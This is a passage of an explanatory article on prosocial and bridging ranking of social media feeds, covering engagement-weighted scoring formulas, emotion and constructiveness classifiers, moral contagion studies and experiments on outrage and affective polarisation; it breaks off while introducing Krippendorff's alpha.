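# Prosocial and bridging ranking of social media posts: measuring emotion and constructiveness, and the effects on outrage and polarisation

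## How feeds are ranked and what prosocial ranking changes

Prosocial ranking orders the posts in a social media feed with the aim of improving relations between people. Most large platforms instead rank posts by engagement, so a post ranks higher if a user is more likely to click on it, like it, reply, share it or keep watching. Engagement is easy to measure, and people who stay longer see more advertising. But insults and alarm also draw reactions, so ranking by engagement may show users more hostility than they would choose. On Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Designers of prosocial feeds try to reward other things, such as careful reasoning in a post or approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

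### The weighted sum

Feeds are ranked because there are too many posts to read. Meta, the owner of Facebook, describes four steps in its ranking. The system gathers the posts a user could see, processes thousands of signals about the posts and the user, makes predictions with more than 100 models, and combines the predictions into a relevance score that sets the order.

X (2026), the company formerly called Twitter, has published the same machinery in more detail for its "For You" feed. Software first collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts, and anything from a blocked account or containing a muted word. A neural network then reads the user's history and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of each of a long list of actions.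 Some are welcome to the platform, like a reply or a repost. Others are complaints: muting the author, blocking them, reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and sorts:

Score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

P(action) is the predicted chance that a given user takes that action on seeing a given post, and w is the action's weight, which is negative for complaints. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, a few thousand candidate posts enter this process and 35 are shown.

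A model trained on behaviour predicts the probabilities, and people at the company choose the weights. X released its weights in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites TechCrunch. Several Slashdot commenters objected that nobody outside the company can check whether the site runs the published code. The trade publication Social Media Today lists the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply or a quote, 20 for copying the post's link, and −234 for a report.

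This example compares two posts about an immigration bill. The measured one explains that the bill adds asylum judges and shortens the deadline for appeals. It also explains that supporters expect faster decisions, while critics expect more wrongful refusals. The inflammatory one calls everyone who votes for the bill a traitor. The weights below are X's from August 2026, and the probabilities are hypothetical.

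| Action | Weight | Measured post: probability | Measured post: points | Inflammatory post: probability | Inflammatory post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 3% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Quote | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.3% | 0.060 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.1% | −0.234 |
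| **Score** | | | **0.157** | | **0.326** |

The measured post scores lower even though it gets more likes and hardly any reports. The other post's replies alone more than make up the difference, and its quotes, reposts and copied links add to its lead. Many of those replies may come from people telling the author off, but a reply earns 5 points whether it is angry or grateful.

A higher predicted chance of a report lowers a post's rank. If that chance rose from 0.1% to about 0.17% for the inflammatory post, the two posts would tie. But the chance is predicted separately for each user, so the penalty applies only in the feeds of users who seem likely to report the post. Someone who already thinks the bill's supporters are traitors probably won't report it, so the penalty has little effect in the feeds of the users who most welcome the insult.

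*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of things that have happened. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong. Reports are far rarer than likes, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the total at all. Scores in such a formula also have no direct interpretation as reach, so double the score doesn't mean double the audience, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, which analysed an earlier release of the company's code.

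Real systems also adjust the sum. For example, X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, and Facebook adds predictions from surveys that ask users whether a post was worth their time. The weights also change. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest code by a user called Mick, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December 2026. With that value the inflammatory post still scores higher, by 0.338 to 0.177. Mick also found a new label for posts that solicit replies, which stops predicted replies from counting, but could not confirm from the public code that the last switch was on. "Engagement-based ranking" therefore loosely describes systems that give engagement most of the weight.

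### Where bridging-based ranking came from

*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, named the proposal to reward something other than engagement. It focuses less on what users see than on what people produce. The paper argues that attention brings money, status and power, so a feed that allocates attention also creates incentives for politicians, journalists and anyone else who needs an audience. If the feed favours divisive posts, ambitious people learn to write them, and careful work goes unseen. Ovadya concedes that researchers disagree about how far feeds cause division, partly because platforms share so little data.

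Because of that focus on producers, Ovadya rejects two popular remedies. The first, a chronological feed, drops the engagement formula but rewards whoever posts most often. WhatsApp shows messages in time order, and Ovadya sees signs in Kenya, India and Brazil that it shares many of the problems of engagement-ranked platforms. The second is to let users choose their own ranking system. This could help a reader who wants a calmer feed, but a politician who gains from outrage would still reach plenty of readers who hadn't chosen one.

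Bridging-based ranking would instead reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive subjects. In Ovadya's toy example of a two-party network, the top post in a green-party member's bridging feed comes from outside the green party and is the only post that members of both parties liked. The most clearly divisive post is at the bottom. The system needs some model of who usually disagrees with whom, which it can build from patterns of likes and shares without analysing the content of the posts. Ovadya cites a few related systems that were already in use, including Birdwatch, Twitter's scheme for letting users add context to misleading tweets, and Polis, a consultation tool that Taiwan has used to find statements supported by opposing groups.

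Prosocial and bridging ranking do not mean showing people the other side's posts to convert them. Ovadya cites evidence that such exposure can increase polarisation.

Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, then widened the proposal from feeds to what they call bridging systems. The proposal now covers anything that directs people's attention, including consultation software and human facilitators who decide who speaks next in a citizens' assembly. A system is bridging to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, so the same feed could be bridging or polarising depending on how heavily its owner weights one number in the formula. They also separate signals from metrics. A signal is a number attached to a single post that helps decide its place, such as a score for courtesy. A metric measures the results of the whole system, for example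 through a survey of how users feel about their opponents. Confusing the two can lead people to wrongly treat a feed full of high-scoring posts as proof that its readers get on better.

### Prosocial, bridging and constructive

"Prosocial" is the broadest term. It comes from social psychology, where it covers behaviour intended to benefit others and strengthen relationships, such as cooperation and mutual aid. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to feeds, and counts posts as prosocial if they have informative, constructive, pro-democracy or divide-bridging qualities. "Bridging" is narrower and covers only posts that build understanding or trust between groups that are at odds. One form of it, diverse approval, ranks a post by how much groups that usually disagree all value it. "Constructive" describes the text itself. A classifier, which is a program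 that sorts or scores text, scores the post from 0 to 1 for a quality such as reasoning, curiosity, compassion or respect.

A classifier for constructive attributes should give a high score to a long, courteous post that argues for a near-total ban on abortion if the author gives reasons, treats opponents as decent people and asks them where the argument goes wrong. The same post may well fail on diverse approval, because readers who support abortion rights can find it polite and still not value it. A one-line joke about airline fees would probably do the reverse, pleasing both parties while showing no reasoning or compassion. An appeal for blood donors after a train crash is prosocial in the ordinary sense but doesn't address any political divide.

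Researchers' labels don't always match these distinctions. Two of the five rankers that Stray and colleagues tested have "Uprank Bridging" in their names, but both use classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that score a post's wording for constructive attributes like compassion and curiosity. The scores don't account for whether any group approves of the post. It is plausible that such language helps opponents understand each other, but this remains a hypothesis until someone measures its effect on readers.

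Prosocial ranking aims to make disagreement less hostile, not to reduce it. Stray and colleagues see conflict as a basic feature of democracy that need not do harm, but becomes harmful when it turns into loyalty to one's own side and hostility to the other. Ovadya and Thorburn likewise want to change how people conduct a conflict and leave the substance of the debate alone. On this view, the courteous abortion post succeeds even if it changes nobody's mind about abortion. A system that ranks strictly by diverse approval might still rank that post low, so the choice of measure can work against the stated aim.

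### How researchers measure the effect

If bridging means causing more trust, only an experiment on people can show that a feed does it. Most experiments track affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. This differs from disagreement over policy, since two neighbours can vote against each other on every tax and still like each other.

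The usual instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. The gap falls to 48 if the rating of Republicans rises to 27, but also if the rating of Democrats falls to 73. Cooling towards one's own party isn't what people usually mean by building bridges, so it's worth checking which rating moved.

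Researchers often combine the thermometer with other questions. Stray and colleagues add social distance questions, which ask how close a relationship people would accept with members of the other party. The answers are on different scales, so the combined index needs a common unit. This is usually the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations means that the average moved by 3% of that spread. A drop of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th on a bell-shaped distribution.

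In the same experiment, the index fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, while the thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues put the average growth of that gap at 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the effect is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth. Both descriptions are accurate, but either one alone would give the wrong impression of the effect's size.

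To tell whether a new ranking caused a change, researchers randomly assign users either to that ranking or to a control group that keeps the ordinary one. If users chose for themselves, calmer people might pick the calmer feed, and their calmness would look like an effect of the ranking. With random assignment, the groups start out alike apart from chance differences, and an election or a scandal affects them equally. The comparison becomes less reliable if more people drop out of one group than another, for instance because the new feed annoys them, so careful experimenters check who left.

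The groups can still differ by chance. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p < 0.05, which means that chance would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty if the new feed had no effect. A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter if the experiment is very large, and a small experiment can miss an important effect.

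The one-in-twenty rule also fails if researchers make enough comparisons. Someone who measures ten unrelated outcomes for a useless feed has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Preregistration limits this by having researchers put on record, before analysing the data, which outcomes they will examine and how. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten outcomes, along with the decision to pool all five rankers into one comparison against the control group. Pooling gives a steadier estimate because it uses more people, but an average over five rankers can hide one that works well and another that does nothing.

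## Measuring emotion in posts and in readers

A system that ranks posts by something other than engagement needs another score for each post, and emotion is an obvious candidate. If angry posts make a feed hostile, a designer could detect them and move them down. The emotion "in" a post can mean several things, however. Suppose a commuter writes, "Great, third cancelled train this week. Thanks so much." The writer expresses annoyance at the rail company. A fellow passenger who reads the post may feel amused, a train driver may feel hurt, and someone else may press a laughing-face button. A ranking system could use the emotion the writer expresses, the emotions readers feel, or the reactions they click, and the resulting feeds would differ.

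### Author, target, reader and reaction button

Most research on emotion in text measures what the author expresses. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), a study of posts that combine text and images, distinguishes this from what the author privately felt. Researchers can seldom ask the author, so they usually ask other people to read the post and name the emotion. According to *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), an entrant's account of a competition for language software, systems had to predict the emotion that most readers would infer in the speaker. The task explicitly excluded the speaker's true emotion and the emotion that the text evoked in readers.

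Outsiders can misread an author's emotion. The commuter's "thanks so much" is sarcastic, but a program that has learned to link "thanks" with gratitude may label it as grateful. Dialect can also mislead, since swearing can signal anger in one group of friends and affection in another. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels with the post authors' own and found that human raters did better when they were demographically similar to the author. Telling a language model about the author's background helped only marginally. Many classifiers also see only text, so they would probably label a photo of a flooded kitchen captioned "Monday" as neutral.

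Emotion labels usually don't record what the emotion is aimed at. An angry post about a bus timetable and an angry post about Republicans can get the same anger score, although only the second affects relations between the parties. Researchers can search for the names of parties and politicians, but this counts neutral mentions and misses insults that name nobody. They can also ask raters whether the author is hostile to the other party. Raters still need context, because "they should be ashamed" has no clear target without the post it replies to, and someone may quote an insult only to condemn it.

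Readers can feel differently about the same post, so no single label on the text can capture their reactions. The direct method is to ask people after each post how angry or happy it made them. Few people will answer such questions for long, and tired respondents answer carelessly. Their answers also don't show whom they are angry with. If a commuter posts angrily about a rail company, one reader may share that anger and another may be angry with the commuter, but both would report feeling angry.

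A reaction button records a public choice from a short menu. Platforms collect these choices from huge numbers of people at little cost, and Facebook has used them in its ranking. But a laughing face under a politician's speech may be mockery, and an angry face under a news report about animal cruelty is probably aimed at the culprit, not the journalist. People of different ages and cultures may also use the same symbol differently. Many readers don't react, so the totals describe only those who do.

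### Sentiment scores and multi-emotion models

Sentiment analysis gives a text a single score from negative to positive. The simplest programs count words from a list:

Sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

Newer programs learn from texts that people have labelled and take account of context, so "not happy" no longer counts as happy. They still place each text on a single scale from negative to positive, so grief is grouped with contempt, and gratitude with gloating.

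A multi-emotion model gives the text a separate score for each of several emotions. Researchers have trained many such models on GoEmotions (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 58,000 English Reddit comments that raters labelled with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. Most earlier datasets used variations on six emotions, of which only joy was clearly pleasant. GoEmotions has 12 positive emotions, including gratitude, caring and admiration, and separates anger from annoyance and disapproval.

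Three raters labelled each comment without seeing its author or forum, and two more joined if the three had no label in common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, which people tend to express with words such as "thanks" and "lol", and lowest for grief and nervousness. Reddit's users lean young and male, and the raters were all native English speakers from India. Demszky and colleagues cite evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion along largely the same dimensions, but still list the choice of raters as a possible source of bias.

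To train a model, they dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. They then used 80% of the remaining comments to adjust BERT, a Google language model that had already learned general patterns from a large body of text. A final layer computes a number z for each emotion and converts it into a score from 0 to 1:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The conversion runs separately for each emotion, so the scores needn't add up to 1. One comment in the dataset ends "I'm actually off my bed laughing", and raters labelled it with surprise and amusement. A good model can give both a score of 0.9. During training, each emotion adds a penalty of −ln(score) if the raters chose it and −ln(1 − score) if they didn't. Since they chose amusement for this comment, a score of 0.9 for amusement would add 0.11, and a score of 0.1 would add 2.30. The training program adjusts the model in small steps to reduce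 the total penalty.

The usual measure of accuracy combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the comments flagged for an emotion that deserve the label according to the raters, and recall is the share of the comments deserving the label that the model finds. F1 combines them and equals 1 for a perfect model:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 2020 model had an average F1 of 0.46 over all 28 labels, with 0.86 for gratitude, 0.47 for anger and 0 for grief. It found 66% of the angry comments, but only 36% of the comments it flagged for anger had been labelled angry by raters. If a feed had moved every flagged comment down, it would have been wrong about nearly two thirds of them, though some of those would have been comments expressing a similar emotion, such as annoyance.

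Precision also depends on how common an emotion is. If a classifier finds 66% of angry posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 35% of its flags are right in a feed where 4% of posts are angry, rising to about 77% where 20% are angry. Demszky and colleagues balanced the emotions in their sample, so their figures don't transfer directly to a live feed.

The same model scores much higher with fewer categories. Its average F1 was 0.64 with six emotions plus neutral, and 0.69 when it sorted comments only into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. But the six-emotion version puts all 12 positive emotions under "joy", so thanking a nurse and laughing at an opponent get the same label. A designer who wants to reward gratitude without rewarding ridicule needs the finer labels, on which the models make more mistakes.

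Progress on this dataset has been modest. The best model in *Emo Pillars* (2025) reached about 0.55 after training on it. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared newer systems, including GPT-6 Luna (a general language model from OpenAI) and tabularisai (an emotion classifier), on four broad emotions. The test data included GoEmotions and the German part of BRIGHTER, a multilingual collection.

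| F1 | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, GoEmotions | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| tabularisai, GoEmotions | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Luna, BRIGHTER German | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| tabularisai, BRIGHTER German | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The general model is clearly worse on GoEmotions, which is in English, and clearly better on the German dataset. Its low scores on GoEmotions probably partly reflect the habits of that dataset's raters, which a classifier can learn from similar examples, rather than an inability to recognise fear in English. *Emo Pillars* notes that these raters agreed little with each other, and their disagreement limits how closely any model can match their labels.

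Disagreement between readers can be useful information. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models with a model trained on GoEmotions. The general models were better at naming an emotion than at reproducing how much people disagree about it. As a result, a joke that half the readers find funny and half find cruel could get the same score as one that everybody finds mildly funny, although the two would affect a divided audience very differently.

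### Scoring three posts

These three invented posts show how much depends on the choice of measure.

- **Sad story:** "Dad died on Tuesday. A nurse stayed all night so that he wasn't alone. I'm heartbroken, and I want to thank her."
- **Angry complaint:** "I'm furious that the council has cut the number 9 bus. Its own survey counted 400 passengers a day, many on their way to the hospital. The decision is unfair and cruel, and the savings it quotes are wrong. I hope it will publish the figures."
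- **Cheerful insult:** "Wonderful evening! I love the other party's convention. It's so funny to watch sheep clap for clowns."

A simple word list finds one positive word in the sad story ("thank") and three negative ones ("died", "alone", "heartbroken"), which gives (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5. It counts "alone" as negative despite the "wasn't" before it. The complaint has one positive word and four negative ones, so it scores −0.6. The insult has three positive words and no negative ones, because "sheep" and "clowns" are ordinary nouns, so it scores the maximum of 1. The other scores in the table are hypothetical, but a good classifier could plausibly produce them.

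| Post | Sentiment | Sadness | Gratitude | Anger | Amusement | Hostility to the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad story | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Angry complaint | −0.6 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Cheerful insult | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Ranking posts by positive tone puts a cheerful insult first and a complaint last. A better sentiment model might not change this, since the person who wrote the insult really is in a good mood.

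Separate emotion scores help only partly. Ranking posts by gratitude puts the sad story first, but the insult (0.05) still ranks above the complaint (0.01). Demoting anger puts the complaint last again. The insult comes last only when the formula accounts for the target of the hostility. Gratitude minus hostility to the other party gives 0.69 for the sad story, −0.02 for the complaint and −0.90 for the insult. The complaint's evidence still doesn't raise its score, because giving evidence isn't an emotion.

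### Moral outrage and how far it spreads

Moral outrage is anger or disgust at someone who seems to have violated a moral standard. "I'm furious, I dropped my phone" expresses anger but not moral outrage. Researchers build an outrage classifier by asking people to mark which posts express outrage, then training a model to reproduce their judgements. The raters have to decide whether the author blames somebody for a wrong, which is harder than spotting anger. One of the two Jigsaw-based rankers that Stray and colleagues tested moves posts down for moral outrage. Such a ranker might well move the bus complaint down, because it calls the council's decision unfair and cruel.

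Raters may also overestimate outrage. A 2023 study led by the psychologist William Brady investigated whether people perceive more outrage in social media posts than the authors express. According to Carriere's comment on the study, people who saw a feed full of posts whose outrage readers overestimate judged their whole network to be more outraged. A classifier trained on the judgements of readers who overestimate outrage will probably overestimate it too.

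*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) tested software on a related task, detecting moral language of any kind. MFormer, a language model trained for the purpose, agreed with human labels on 76% of tweets. GPT-4.1-nano, a small general model, agreed on 72%, and the better of two traditional word lists on 70%. When the software also had to identify the type of moral concern, the best accuracy was only 55%, achieved by a word list.

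Outrage matters for ranking because it may attract the reactions that raise a post's rank under engagement formulas. Brady and his colleagues reported in 2017 that political tweets spread further if they contained "moral-emotional" words, which carry both moral judgement and emotion. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more sharing, a pattern the researchers called moral contagion.

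In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) questioned whether word counts can show that moral language makes posts spread. They invented an absurd theory of "XYZ contagion", that the letters X, Y and Z make a message spread, and tested it in the same way. The letters predicted more sharing in four of their six collections of tweets. Longer posts contain more of most letters and most kinds of words, and some subjects are both popular and rich in moral vocabulary, so the number of moral words in a post can predict sharing even if the words don't cause it.

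The debate led to a much larger test. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study on 849,266 messages in a preregistered analysis and found that each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The increases multiply, so three words correspond to about 40% more sharing (1.12³). The pattern also appeared when GPT-3.5 replaced the word list. The entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, gives the average as 13%.

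This makes it unlikely that the pattern was a chance result in a few datasets, but it doesn't show that the words cause the sharing. Posts that express outrage may differ from calm ones in other ways, such as the event they discuss.

The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed nine political datasets from the earlier dispute, examining moral language in general while controlling for emotional and moral-emotional language. When they measured moral language with a word list, it was associated with significantly more sharing in three datasets and less in one, the MeToo tweets. When they used labels from a language model, it was associated with significantly more sharing in all four of these and in three others. For tweets about gun control, changing from the word list to the model's labels moved the estimate from no significant effect to 3.7 times as many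 retweets. Differences this large are a reason to be cautious about any single figure, including 12%.

The link between emotional language and sharing also depends on the setting. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) studied about 830,000 posts by American news media in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. Moral-emotional words were associated with 10% to 17% more sharing in every dataset, and positive words with 2% to 11% less. Ordinary negative words were associated with slightly less sharing for conservative media on Facebook, but with more sharing in the other datasets. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue as the fault of individuals. The effect weakened or reversed for problems of governance. Verified accounts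 also gained less from emotional language than unverified ones.

### Emotions in Twitter's engagement feed

Studies of sharing can't measure how much of the anger in a feed comes from the ranking, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ranked. Smitha Milli and colleagues addressed this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment.

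The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, and hid them during collection. They also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each participant then saw both sets in random order. For every tweet, the survey asked how happy, angry, sad or anxious the author seemed, how the tweet made the participant feel, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, it also asked about the author's leaning, any hostility to the participant's political opponents, and whether the participant now felt better or worse about each side.

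The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets only | +0.37 |
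| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The difference in anger stands out, especially in political tweets, where 0.75 is equivalent to a move from the 50th percentile to about the 77th. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms choose algorithms that bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. A score for overall mood could have hidden this, because increases in happiness and sadness can cancel out.

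The researchers preregistered the outcomes, and every difference in the table remained significant after a strict correction for 26 comparisons. GPT-4 also labelled the tweets for the authors' emotions, political leaning and hostility, and its labels showed a similar pattern to the participants' judgements. This is reassuring because the two methods had different weaknesses. GPT-4 couldn't see images or linked pages, while the participants could but might misjudge an author because of their own politics.

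The comparison covers what the algorithm selected on one occasion, so it can't show lasting effects on opinions. Participants also answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row, which isn't how people normally use Twitter. They were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. But the algorithm also affects the chronological feed by influencing whom people follow and what they post, so the full effect of engagement-based ranking could be larger than measured here.

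Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build another feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They put the ten highest-scoring tweets in the new feed and broke ties at random. Compared with the engagement feed, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, both in what authors expressed and in what readers felt. It was also less partisan and contained less hostility between the parties.

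But most of that improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own party. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before, and readers' feelings about either party did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed. A user who dislikes insults may dislike only those aimed at their own side, so a calmer feed can still be one-sided.

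Milli and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing how they broke ties. When two tweets had the same number of points, they put the one without partisan hostility first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more of their own side. These results all come from a simulation with about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few friendly tweets from opponents to choose from. The simulation also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them from a small number of surveys.

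### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured the values that posts express, such as tradition, caring or protection of nature. It didn't measure anger, but in August 2026 several news reports, including 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), described it as proof that X promotes "ragebait", slang for posts meant to provoke angry reactions.

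Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire about the 19 basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, and a browser extension collected their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements scored the posts for the same 19 values. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

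They compared these results with each user's own priorities using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15 across all users, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A preregistered repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and held back posts that expressed caring or concern for others.

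Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are the cause. People tended to like or repost posts that expressed values they shared, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like in code the company published in 2023, and 10 times as much in the August 2026 weights. If a Democrat replies to a post to object, the system may show them more posts like it, which provoke more objections.

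This explanation is plausible but has little direct support. The analysis of participants' own behaviour used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, probably only about 65 of them replies. Epstein and colleagues say that a larger study needs to test the causal claim. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary, goes further than the paper by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although the figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

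*斯坦福大学研究* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Engadget in reporting that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had since cut its recommendations of anger-provoking content by a factor of ten. This figure can't be compared with the study's results because they include no count of such content.

### Indiana University's design

One way to fix a feed that treats every reply as a sign of interest is to examine the content of the replies. CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, took this approach in a design that reached the final of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues later tested five rankers, three of which came from the competition, but they did not test the Indiana design.

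The system considers whether the emotions a post evokes are positive or negative and whether the responses include harmful reactions. It also estimates how widely the users who engage with the post are spread across the political spectrum. It raises posts that draw positive responses from a varied audience and lowers posts that are toxic or provoke toxic responses.

Each measure compensates for a weakness in the other. Ranking posts only by the political range of their audience would favour fights, since an insult to one party can attract members of both. Ranking them only by positive responses would favour a cheerful insult if only the author's own side replied. Using both measures should rank the insult low in either case, because the responses would be hostile or come from only one side.

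The sad story and the bus complaint are harder cases. People may answer the story with "I'm so sorry" and "this is heartbreaking", which a sentiment program could count as negative even though the replies are kind. Supporters of the bus route may reply "disgraceful!" and mean the council. A system that measures only tone would penalise both posts, so the emotion and target of each reply matter as much as those of the post. Replies also come only from the few people who choose to write. A new post has no replies, so the system must either show it to some users first or predict their responses from the text.

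## Scoring constructive qualities in text

Emotion scores don't account for the evidence in the bus complaint, but a classifier trained to recognise reasoning could score the complaint higher for it. The main classifiers of this kind come from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the Perspective API. This online service scores text from 0 to 1. It began in 2017 with a score for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion.

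In 2024 Jigsaw added experimental scores for seven positive qualities. According to a TIME article reposted by the blog beSpacific, large language models made this practical because they already recognise complex ideas and cost far less to adapt than earlier programs cost to train. Those programs needed millions of labelled examples to spot even a simple form of toxicity.

### The attributes

Stray and colleagues list the seven positive attributes alongside the main negative ones. The last column gives AUC, a measure of accuracy that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

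| Attribute | A text should score high if it… | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | mentions interests, motives or outlooks that the author shares with others | 0.86 |
| Compassion | shows concern or support for other people's feelings | 0.91 |
| Curiosity | asks questions or seeks clarity, to understand a person or idea better | 0.87 |
| Nuance | brings in several points of view, or adds useful detail or context | 0.88 |
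| Personal story | backs up its statements with a personal experience | 0.95 |
| Reasoning | makes specific or well-argued points, without disrespect or provocation | 0.87 |
| Respect | shows appreciation or deference, or accepts that someone else has a point | 0.96 |
| Alienation | treats someone as inferior or an outsider, or sets "us" against "them" | 0.93 |
| Fearmongering | deliberately stirs up alarm about an issue | 0.93 |
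| Stereotyping | makes a general claim about the members of a group | 0.88 |
| Moral outrage | directs anger or disgust at someone who seems to violate the author's moral standards | 0.93 |
| Scapegoating | blames someone for the faults of others | 0.91 |
| Identity attack | attacks someone because of their identity | 0.97 |
| Insult | insults a person or a group | 0.97 |

The story about the nurse should score high on personal story and respect, and low on reasoning. The cheerful insult, which got the best sentiment score of the three invented posts, should score high on insult and alienation. The bus complaint should score high on reasoning. But the classifier's only input is the text, so the complaint would get the same score even if the council survey's count of 400 passengers were made up.

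### How raters labelled the comments

The classifiers learn from people's judgements. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) includes Jigsaw's summary of how it built three of them. Between three and ten raters read each comment and tagged the attributes they found. The label for each attribute is the share of raters who tagged it, so a comment that six of ten raters found constructive gets 0.6 for constructiveness.

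A curiosity score of 0.8 is meant as an 80% chance that a reader would find the comment curious, not as a measure of how curious it is. A dull question that is clearly curious ("What time does it start?") could score higher than a thoughtful one that half the readers take to be sarcastic.

Raters often disagree about such qualities. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

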